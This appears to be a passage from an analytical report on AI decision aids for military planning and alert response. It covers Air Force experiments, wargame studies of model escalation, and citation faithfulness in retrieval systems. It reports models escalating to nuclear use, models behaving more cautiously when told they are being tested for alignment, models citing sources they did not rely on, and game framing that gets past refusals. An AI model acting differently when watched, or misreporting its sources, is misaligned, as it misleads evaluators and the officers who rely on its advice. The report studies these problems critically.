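DASH-3, in September 2025, compared the tools with human crews at generating full courses of action, for problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. Human crews took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

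The Air Force's account compares the best of several tools with the human crews as a whole. If seven tools were equally good, with 85 per cent of their options viable in the long run, and judges marked 30 options from each, the best would be expected to score about 93 per cent by luck alone. Such luck can't explain the 49-point gap between the best tool and the crews, but a buyer who picks a tool at random shouldn't expect the best tool's 97 per cent. The account doesn't give the other tools' scores, which would help show how a typical tool performs.

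In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organisers had also deliberately taken the human crews outside their normal training, given them an hour, and kept them under stress. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and the humans often forgot what they had read. Real staff would work with familiar systems and data, so 48 per cent is probably a poor estimate of how they normally perform, though it may be a fair estimate for the first hour of an unplanned war.

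The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted all the written guidance into a form the software could process. In a real crisis, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever new documents arrived, and the tool's time of "under one minute" doesn't include it.

The Air Force, which runs the programme, judged the options itself. Neither account gives the number of options judged, the criteria for calling one viable, or whether the judges knew which options came from a machine. Because of limitations in the simulator, the organisers did not fully integrate weather into DASH-3, and staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The weather constraint that a tool failed to handle in DASH-2 may therefore have played little part in DASH-3.

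We also do not know whether the winning tool was a language model. Ohlund said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations", and added that language models might not know military jargon, which suggests that some of the tools included one. If the best tool was mainly planning software, little of it could have hallucinated. If it was a language model, the value of his remark depends on how many outputs his team checked. As a rule of thumb, finding no faults in n independent checks is compatible with a true fault rate of up to about 3/n, so the rate could still be 1 per cent after 300 clean outputs.

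Ohlund's statement and the general's complaint about DASH-2 can both be true, because they concern different experiments and an option can be useless without containing an invented fact. Even the best tool in DASH-3 failed on 3 per cent of its options. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can execute.

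### MASH and the later sprint of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in an experiment called MASH, for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint. Different companies wrote the programs, and a government-built "orchestrator" passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that with the tool they could complete five or six in that time.

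His team had also practised for a week, with developers sitting behind them and changing the software in response to their comments. Some of the gain may come from that practice, and his statement doesn't include a count of mistakes. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still "ongoing" and that the early trends resembled previous successes, but he gave no viability figure.

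Accuracy figures matter more when programs are chained. If three programs each get 95 per cent of their outputs right and none corrects an earlier mistake, only about 86 per cent of the final options will be sound (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that a later sprint that year changed the rules of engagement during the battle. This is a good test, because a tool that read the rules only at the start would keep recommending options that were now forbidden. Henley does not report how the tools did.

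None of these results show whether the tools lean towards force, because the tasks mostly assume that force will be used. In DASH-2, the crew had a target and wanted the best weapon to destroy it. A tool built for that job won't suggest a radio call, even if its language model would recommend one when given the option. To measure a lean towards force, researchers have to let the model choose responses that don't use it.

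### What models choose in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations while another model described the consequences. Their paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, reported that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no pattern the researchers could predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear choices were rare outliers, though most of the models produced some. It also cites a 2025 follow-up with similar results for 12 newer models.

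The same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave models and human national-security experts the same wargame, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that they "can be". Both papers report that the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have since replaced all of these models several times, so this study and the one described above are now mainly of historical interest, but most later studies lack this one's comparison with human experts.

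*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' software to measure which targets models strike. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, and in each run the model played all six nations in a 14-turn air conflict. Each nation chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Ten of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, or on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and the military, such as a railway station.

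| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 66.7% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about a third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.77 |

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, so the first two columns should ideally contain only zeros. Dual-use strikes are harder to judge because some are lawful. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so even Llama 3.1 used less than 1.5 per cent of them on civilian targets. With numbers this small, only the gap between Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 in the first column is statistically reliable.

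Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure averaged from three real attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These are rough estimates that Drinkall uses to compare models, but they show a rise over time that a test with only one question would miss.

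Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

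| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it faced itself, so the last column represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme option both times, and the accident rule raised it to the top of the scale. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning alerts, threats and demonstrations, in 95 per cent of games. This is not the share of games in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

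GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Still, an incoming aircraft also imposes a deadline, and a model that passed a test without one might behave differently with eight minutes left.

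Eight of the available actions were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action the models chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. When the models de-escalated, they did so only by using less violence.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models a task closer to an adviser's job: recommending a course of action to a government. They used 151 scenarios written by two experts, and varied the country and the wording to produce about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in between 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these were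 threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers.

A model that picked at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time, so all eight models avoided these options to some extent. It is harder to say whether 8 or 23 per cent is too many, because the questions had no correct answers and no human experts answered them. A single label for a model can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent. Some of the research team work for Scale AI, which builds planning tools for the Pentagon.

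The models ranked differently on questions other than escalation, so a model has no fixed tendency towards force that a buyer could look up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Almost every answer from every model advised countries without nuclear weapons not to pursue them.

### One sentence that changes the answer

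The most current evidence comes from *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high, and every model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times.

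The average rating was 20.7. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

The models' apparent reasons also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models. When the sentence was included, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This shift happened mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. Averaged over all the models, the relative weight of civilian victims did not clearly change.

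Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his question is artificial, with no intelligence, no legal context and no alternative to war. But his result undermines vendors' safety tests if the prompts make it obvious that the model's values are being examined, because the model may be more cautious in the test than in service.

### The same alert, a different recommendation

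A model that picks its words partly at random might recommend sending a fighter in 70 per cent of runs and making a radio call in the other 30. Two officers who asked it the same question would then get different advice 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and neither could tell from her own screen.

Jensen and colleagues measured consistency by asking every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

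*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), by Shrivastava and colleagues, had five models answer crisis questions in their own words and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. All five were much more inconsistent than differences in the answers' phrasing would explain. Their decisions could change when a question was reworded or simply repeated. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

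Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the models were less inconsistent when responding to a specific incident than to a general description of a crisis, probably because a specific incident has fewer sensible responses. Alerts are specific incidents, so advice on them may also vary less. But none of these studies used sensor alerts, so it is unknown how much the advice on the frigate would vary.

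The language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends, which is relevant to an alliance whose officers work in several languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in charge of the only nuclear power in a two-country contest, at the last round of a fixed history, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

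Some changes in advice are reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. When the models advised China, a quarter of the answers that the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. DeepSeek's figure rose by 8 points when the prompt also said that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. That rise is much harder to defend if the rest of the scenario already described the same danger.

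Developers can make a model's repeated answers more alike by reducing the randomness in how it picks words. This hides the inconsistency without removing it, because the model may still answer differently when the same alert is worded differently. A system could instead run each alert through the model several times, in several wordings, and show the officer how the recommendations split. The officer would then at least see when they were closely divided. This would take time and computing power, and unanimous answers could still be wrong.

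### Playing a president and advising a watch officer

A staff officer could fairly object that none of these models was doing her job. Payne's models had an ambitious rival, a national position to defend and options that ran up to nuclear war, and every game produced a winner. A model in that position may continue the story the way such stories usually go. Drinkall's list of targets included "refugee camp", which no competent staff would offer. An assistant on the frigate would have standing orders, live data and mostly routine options, and a person would have to approve anything it suggested.

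Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple-choice questions left out consulting allies, signalling privately and asking for more information. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers to escalation questions, but most of the alternatives they proposed, across all the subjects tested, resembled an option already on the list. The researchers also tested the models as sold, without the instructions, documents and tools that a military system would add, and say that any configured system needs its own evaluation.

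Part of the objection does not apply to their study, because it asked for recommendations and the models still proposed nuclear threats fairly often. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment is evidence against another part. If the game itself had caused the aggression, the human experts who played it should have been as aggressive as the models, but they were not. Drinkall argues that a commercial model's tendencies may well survive retraining for military use, because developers find it hard to remove what a model has learned. This is plausible, but his simulations did not test it.

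Researchers also use games because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the Japanese-language experiment presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models answered. A refusal in a vendor's demonstration therefore gives a buyer only weak evidence of what the model will do when a planning tool words the question differently.

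The percentages shouldn't be applied to a ship or a headquarters. Claude's 86 per cent in Payne's games, for example, doesn't show how often it would recommend firing on an airliner. The models' sensitivity to deadlines, wording and signs of a test is more likely to carry over, because it has appeared in several set-ups, including one in which a model was asked for advice. An armed force would have to measure this sensitivity on its own system, and could do so by adapting the Air Force's experiments. It would only need to add a few targets that the crew should leave alone and count how often the tools recommend striking them.

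## Citing evidence for each claim in a recommendation

A watch officer can check the facts behind a recommended response only if she can find out where each one came from. Developers therefore have language models cite sources for their claims, such as a page in a manual, an intelligence report or a database entry. These citations can be wrong in several ways, some of them hard to notice.

### How the model gets its sources

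Systems that cite their sources generally use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from documents that a search has found. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a RAG system for the Brazilian Air Force that answers questions about military manuals. It runs on one workstation without an internet connection, because analysts may not send classified material over outside networks. It works in six steps:

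1. **Splitting.** Software cuts each manual into pieces of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). Each piece repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence on the boundary is less likely to lose its context. A manual of 100,000 tokens yields about 112 pieces.
2. **Reading the figures.** One program extracts the labels in diagrams, and a small image-reading model writes a caption. Both go into the store with the surrounding text.
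3. **Indexing.** Another model converts each piece into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. The database keeps the document's title and the page number alongside.
4. **First search.** The software converts the analyst's question in the same way and picks out the 20 pieces whose lists are most similar to it.
5. **Re-ranking.** A slower model reads the question together with each of the 20 pieces and scores the match. The software drops weak matches and keeps at most five pieces.
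6. **Answering.** The language model receives the question, those pieces and an instruction to stay within them and name its sources. The stored page numbers let the analyst look them up.

The first search is fast because the software has already calculated the lists of numbers for the manuals, but it can miss exact technical terms. The re-ranking model compares the actual words, which would take far too long for a whole library, so it processes only the first 20 passages. The system then returns five passages, even when a question needs six.

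Dantas and colleagues gave the system a ten-question multiple-choice test about radio waves and antennas, based on a manual for identifying electronic equipment in reconnaissance images. Four Air Force image analysts took the same test with the manual beside them.

| | Correct answers | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
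| System, answer only | 8 | 7.1 |
| System, with a short justification | 8 | 20.3 |

Dantas and colleagues write that the system matched the human score of 8, but only one of the four analysts scored 8, and the other three got everything right. The system took 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, with no justification to check. When it also wrote two to four lines of justification, it took longer than the analyst with the same score. At about two minutes per question, the officer on the frigate could ask four questions before the unidentified aircraft arrived. Better hardware would help, since the model was too big for the workstation's graphics card.

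The pilot shows that such a system can run offline on modest equipment. No analyst worked with it, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone. The questions were about doctrine, not live alerts, and nobody measured the quality of the citations. Dantas and colleagues plan to test analysts with the tool and add automatic checks of its answers against the manual.

### What can be wrong with a citation

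Suppose the model on the frigate writes that a cargo flight was due over the strait at 02:10, and cites an airline schedule. The officer needs four things to be true:

- **The source exists.** The schedule is really in the document store.
- **It supports the claim.** The schedule lists that flight at that time on that date, and not on the following Tuesday.
- **The model used it.** The model took the time from the schedule. It didn't produce the time from its training and attach the schedule afterwards.
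- **Nothing important is missing.** The store doesn't also contain a notice cancelling the flight.

Ordinary software can check that a cited source exists by comparing each citation with the log of retrieved documents. A person or another model has to read the cited passage to check that it supports the claim. Reading the passage won't show whether the model used it, because a citation added after the claim was written looks the same as one the model relied on. Someone also has to search beyond the cited documents to find missing evidence. A citation that meets all four conditions can still point to a false document, a problem covered in the next section.

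Developers can have a model cite sources as it writes, or have it write the answer first and then search for sources. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) says that citing while writing grounds the answer more firmly in the documents. But the model may still draw the answer from its training and cite whichever passage looks suitable, so a citation doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the cited passage.

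### Citation recall and precision

Researchers mostly measure support, using two ratios:

citation recall = supported claims / all claims

citation precision = supporting citations / all citations

If a recommendation has ten claims and twelve citations, and the cited sources support eight of the claims, recall is 8/10, or 80 per cent. If nine of the citations support the claim they accompany, precision is 9/12, or 75 per cent. A buyer needs both figures, because a developer could raise precision by having the model cite sources only for the claims that are easiest to support, which would lower recall. The buyer also needs to know which claims lack support, because an unsupported "no civil flights scheduled" could lead to an airliner being shot down, while an unsupported remark about the weather may be harmless.

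Even when most claims are supported, many recommendations can contain at least one that is not. If each of ten claims has an independent 95 per cent chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would require a chance of about 99.5 per cent for each claim. In practice, failures tend to cluster, because one misread report can leave several claims unsupported. With the same 95 per cent rate per claim, more than 60 per cent of recommendations would then be fully supported, but never more than 95 per cent.

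Vendors and researchers also use these words loosely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research software, has a "citation precision" test that a passage passes if it supports some key points of the statement, so a schedule with the right flight but the wrong date could pass. In studies of search, "recall" usually means the share of relevant documents that the software found.

### How often the sources support the claims

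The best measurements come from tests of "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the three top-ranked open-source systems on 20 questions from a standard benchmark.

| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | about 31% |
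| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. In most of AI-Q's errors, the sentence matched the material the model had received, but its citations were missing or incomplete, or it relied on uncited notes. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the source documents, a fault that a programmer could fix. TrajectoryKit's failure is much more worrying because the small model it ran on repeatedly attributed invented, precise statistics to real sources.

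These systems pass information along a chain of models, and Hirsch and colleagues traced where errors entered the chain in AI-Q. They found faults in 3.8 per cent of extracts copied from a single document, compared with 70.8 per cent of sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents. So they gave the extracts, instead of the notes, to the model that writes the final report. On a larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so part of the gain may be due to chance, but copied extracts are also easier for an officer to check than a model's notes.

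Commercial products did better in an older test, which used a different measure. *ReportBench* (2025) found that 78.9 per cent of the cited statements in OpenAI's Deep Research reports matched their sources, compared with 72.9 per cent in Gemini's. OpenAI's reports averaged about 88 cited statements, of which roughly 19 did not match. The number of citations is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini's reports had the most citations that counted as effective, about 111 each, but Perplexity's citations were more accurate.

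All of these tests used general questions and publicly available sources. A short assessment based on five passages should be easier to cite correctly than a long web report, so models may cite evidence more accurately for alerts than they did in these tests. But Hirsch and colleagues left tables of numbers out of their measurements, and much of the evidence for an alert is numerical.

### Whether the model used the source

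Faithfulness is harder to measure, because testers have to change the evidence and see whether the citation changes. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, five passages and asked for one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in its answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. The original source was still there, so a model that cited by meaning should have kept the same citation.

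In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

The citation moved for 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 per cent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9 per cent on a set about other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably more faithful than the original, and one was worse on the web pages, at 5.9 per cent. That makes sense, since the training took no account of citations. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

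Larger models can also cite documents they didn't use to form a claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reports a test of a model with 104 billion parameters that was trained to cite its sources. After the testers added the model's own statement to a random document, the model cited that document in 12 per cent of cases. Both models are old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

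Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model that cites the altered passage could be said to be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the passage now contains the added words. They haven't checked by hand how often this alternative explanation fits. It fits the Ledger case badly, because the four added words don't name the film and so don't support the claim.

Research on a model's internal workings is consistent with these test results. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) altered the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B to find which parts determine whether it adds a citation. They concluded that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. On the frigate, two reports might name the same airfield, one stating that fighters took off at 01:50 and the other that the runway is closed. A model that matches names could cite either report for the claim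 that fighters took off.

A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited passage to make the claim. For a single decision, faithfulness matters fairly little if the passage supports the claim, and support should come first. Faithfulness matters more when a source changes. If intelligence staff withdraw a report, they will want to find every recommendation that relied on it, and unfaithful citations would lead them to the wrong ones. A model can also keep making a claim from its training data after the claim is out of date. Developers can test faithfulness by removing the cited passage and running the model again. If the model still makes the claim and no other passage supports it, the model probably didn't need the source.

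### Evidence that the search left out

Citation recall and precision do not measure whether a recommendation left out a relevant source, such as a cancellation notice. Published studies of search measure something related, the share of the sources cited by experts that a system finds. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best research agent found 21 per cent. In a re-test of three current agents, the best found 25 per cent, mostly because the agents listed more papers, many of them irrelevant. *ReportBench* gives a figure of about 3 per cent for OpenAI's product, partly because the product's reports cited only ten sources on average.

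These figures count missing sources of every kind, but leaving out a source that agrees with the others does little harm. An armed force could measure how often recommendations omit contradictory sources, because it knows what is in its own document store. Testers could add one document that contradicts the likely answer, such as the cancellation notice, and count how often the recommendation mentions it. They should also record whether the search missed the document or the model left it out, since the two faults need different fixes.

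### Checking by a second model and by people

An officer with eight minutes can't read every cited passage. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, people took about ten minutes to check one sentence against the material the model had received. Developers therefore often have a second language model read each claim and its cited passage and rate the support, for example as full, partial or none.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors at judging whether citations support the claims they are attached to. They used answers from 45 entries in a public competition and collected about 11,000 human verdicts. On the 6,742 citations that people judged without seeing GPT-4o's verdict, GPT-4o and the assessors agreed 56 per cent of the time. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed about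 34 per cent of the time, so the agreement is above chance but modest. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the competing systems in a similar order, which makes GPT-4o more useful for comparing systems than for judging a single claim.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human assessors, giving the verdict "no support" 1,211 times to their 2,338. It rated 17 per cent of the citations that the humans marked "no support" as fully supported. A cautious system could flag every citation that GPT-4o rated below full support. This would have caught the other 83 per cent, but it would also have flagged more than half of all the citations, and an officer would soon learn to ignore the flags.

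However, the human assessors also made many mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 of the disagreements, and that person sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others had apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o's errors included treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing. On the frigate, it could matter a great deal if a model similarly confused "state aircraft", which can include customs and police aircraft, with "military aircraft".

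When assessors could see GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, agreement rose to 72 per cent. They were judging different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but some assessors may simply have deferred to the model. The section on automation bias covers whether citations themselves encourage this. Adding more models may not solve the problem. On the disputed cases, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human assessors, so two models can miss the same errors.

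Hirsch and colleagues used a newer checker, GPT-5 mini, to sort sentences into six categories. It matched the agreed human verdict on 76 per cent of 50 sentences. Its Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.62 against the human verdicts, compared with 0.71 between two people. That is encouraging, but with only 50 sentences the true match rate could be from about 63 to 86 per cent. A checker of this quality is accurate enough to help an officer decide which citation to open first, but not to certify a recommendation.

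### What US intelligence analysts have to do

American intelligence agencies had rules for citing evidence long before they had language models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets these rules in numbered Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). The two main directives date from January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

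ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a citation whenever the text names a source or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The citation should lead to the most original suitable source and must give its originator, date and an identifier for finding it. When a source's quality affects a judgement, analysts add a description that may cover the source's age, access to the facts, possible bias and risk of deception. The directive also strongly encourages analysts to summarise which sources matter most and which conflict.

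ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, covers the reasoning. Analysts must separate what the intelligence contains from what they assume or conclude. They should assess plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information and identify what would change their judgement. When they express likelihood in words, they have to use a fixed scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
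| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, but ICD 203 forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. Its likelihood scale is less suitable for alerts. In the earlier worked example, a 1 per cent chance of attack justified a radio call, and so would a 0.2 per cent chance. An alert recommendation should give the number, because "almost no chance" would hide that the call is justified.

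Both directives cover the analysis that intelligence agencies distribute and were not written for a ship's watch officer. ICD 206 lets analysts in a crisis or a unit-level operation publish first and add the sources up to 30 days later. That delay may be acceptable when the analyst has read the sources herself, but an officer who has to judge a machine's claims within minutes needs the sources immediately.

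ODNI has since extended the rules to AI. A standard issued in December 2024 sets out how agencies should cite public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to design AI so that their staff can follow ICDs 203 and 206 where relevant. Agencies must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable, and staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's recommendations. These provisions set no minimum rate of citation support.

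### A citation requirement for alert recommendations

Adapted to alerts, the two older directives suggest a rule along the following lines. Before she decides, the officer should have:

- a label on every claim, marking it as a measurement, a calculation, a statement from a document, an assumption or a judgement;
- for each factual claim, a link that opens the exact passage or record, with its originator, its time and a copied extract;
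- a note on any known weakness of the source, such as its age;
- the contrary evidence that the search found, and a list of the databases that it couldn't reach;
- at least one alternative explanation, with probabilities as numbers and the basis for them;
- the new information that would change the recommendation.

The software should block any citation to a document that the search didn't return, and mark any factual claim that its checker doesn't find fully supported. On the frigate, the claims might look like this:

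| Claim | Kind | What the link opens |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is 60 nautical miles away, closing at 420 knots | Measurement | The radar record for 02:14, with its margin of error |
| It will arrive in about eight and a half minutes | Calculation | The formula and the two measurements |
| A cargo flight was due here at 02:10 | Document | The entry in yesterday's airline schedule |
| The airline cancelled that flight at 23:40 | Document (contrary) | The cancellation notice |
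| The aircraft is probably civilian | Judgement | The claims it rests on, its probability and what would change it |

Because the system cites the contrary evidence, the officer can see that the last row has lost its best support. If the system had cited only the schedule, every factual claim would still have had a genuine source, and both ratios could have been 100 per cent.

To test this, a buyer could ask the developer to report citation recall and precision on realistic alerts, with separate figures for claims that would change the recommended response if they were false. Testers would also run the removal test for faithfulness and the test with a planted contrary document. The section on human review considers how much of the cited evidence an officer can absorb in eight minutes.

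### Sources the officer may not open

Some of the best evidence will come from reports the officer isn't cleared to read. ICD 206 allows analysts to leave out parts of a citation that would reveal too much, if someone with the right access can still find the source. Agencies also write "tearlines", versions of a report at a lower classification. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines at the lowest level that still protects the source. A tearline lets the officer check the claim against a summary, though she has to trust whoever wrote it.

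If there is no tearline, a cleared analyst could check the passage and record the result, or an automatic checker could run on the classified network and pass down only its result. Given the error rates above, the display should show whether a person or a program checked the passage.

Hiding the identity of sources also makes it hard to tell whether two reports come from the same agent. Giving all of an agent's reports the same anonymous label would show the overlap without identifying the agent, although in very sensitive cases even the label might reveal too much.

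Under ICD 505, if a model could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output by default takes the highest classification of that data. A single top-secret report in the store could therefore prevent the officer from reading any of the recommendation, unless staff have grounds to give the recommendation a lower classification. The simplest remedy is to search only documents she is allowed to read, though this leaves out evidence. The recommendation should then include a notice that the search was restricted.

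### Raw sensor data

ICD 206 counts data records and databases as sources, so a system can cite a radar return. Because the data keep changing, a link to "the track" opened at 02:20 will show a different position from the one the model received at 02:14. The software therefore has to save a copy of the record when the model receives it. ICD 206 similarly requires the agency to keep a record of web posts and telephone calls for at least a year.

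The link should also lead to the original data, not just to a machine-written description of it. In the Brazilian system, the language model receives a caption when a question concerns a diagram, so its answer can match the caption and still be wrong about the diagram. Similarly, "no transponder reply" is a conclusion that software draws, so the link should lead to a record of when the ship sent its queries and whether the receiver was working.

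### Judgements that no document can support

No document will establish that the pilot is testing the ship's reactions, or that a radio call is a better response than sending a fighter. The second claim may depend on how the officer weighs a false alarm against a missed attack. Citing a source for either claim would make it look better supported than it is. The system should list the facts and assumptions behind each judgement and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, as ICD 203 requires of human analysts.

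Unsupported judgements are hard to score. If testers count every one as a failure, developers have a reason to attach weak citations to judgements or leave the judgements out. ICD 203 warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, and the officer probably needs the judgement more than another fact about the aircraft's speed. But if testers exclude judgements from the count, a developer can improve the score by labelling doubtful facts as judgements. Testers would have to check a sample of the labels by hand, and two careful people may well disagree about how to label a sentence such as "the aircraft is behaving like an airliner".

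## How false or planted information reaches a commander

A commander rarely sees the source material behind a recommendation. By the time a claim reaches her, several people and programs have summarised, combined and reformatted it. Any of them can introduce an error or remove the signs that would have made a reader suspicious. In spring 2026, a false claim about a Chinese ship got most of the way through such a chain before anyone stopped it.

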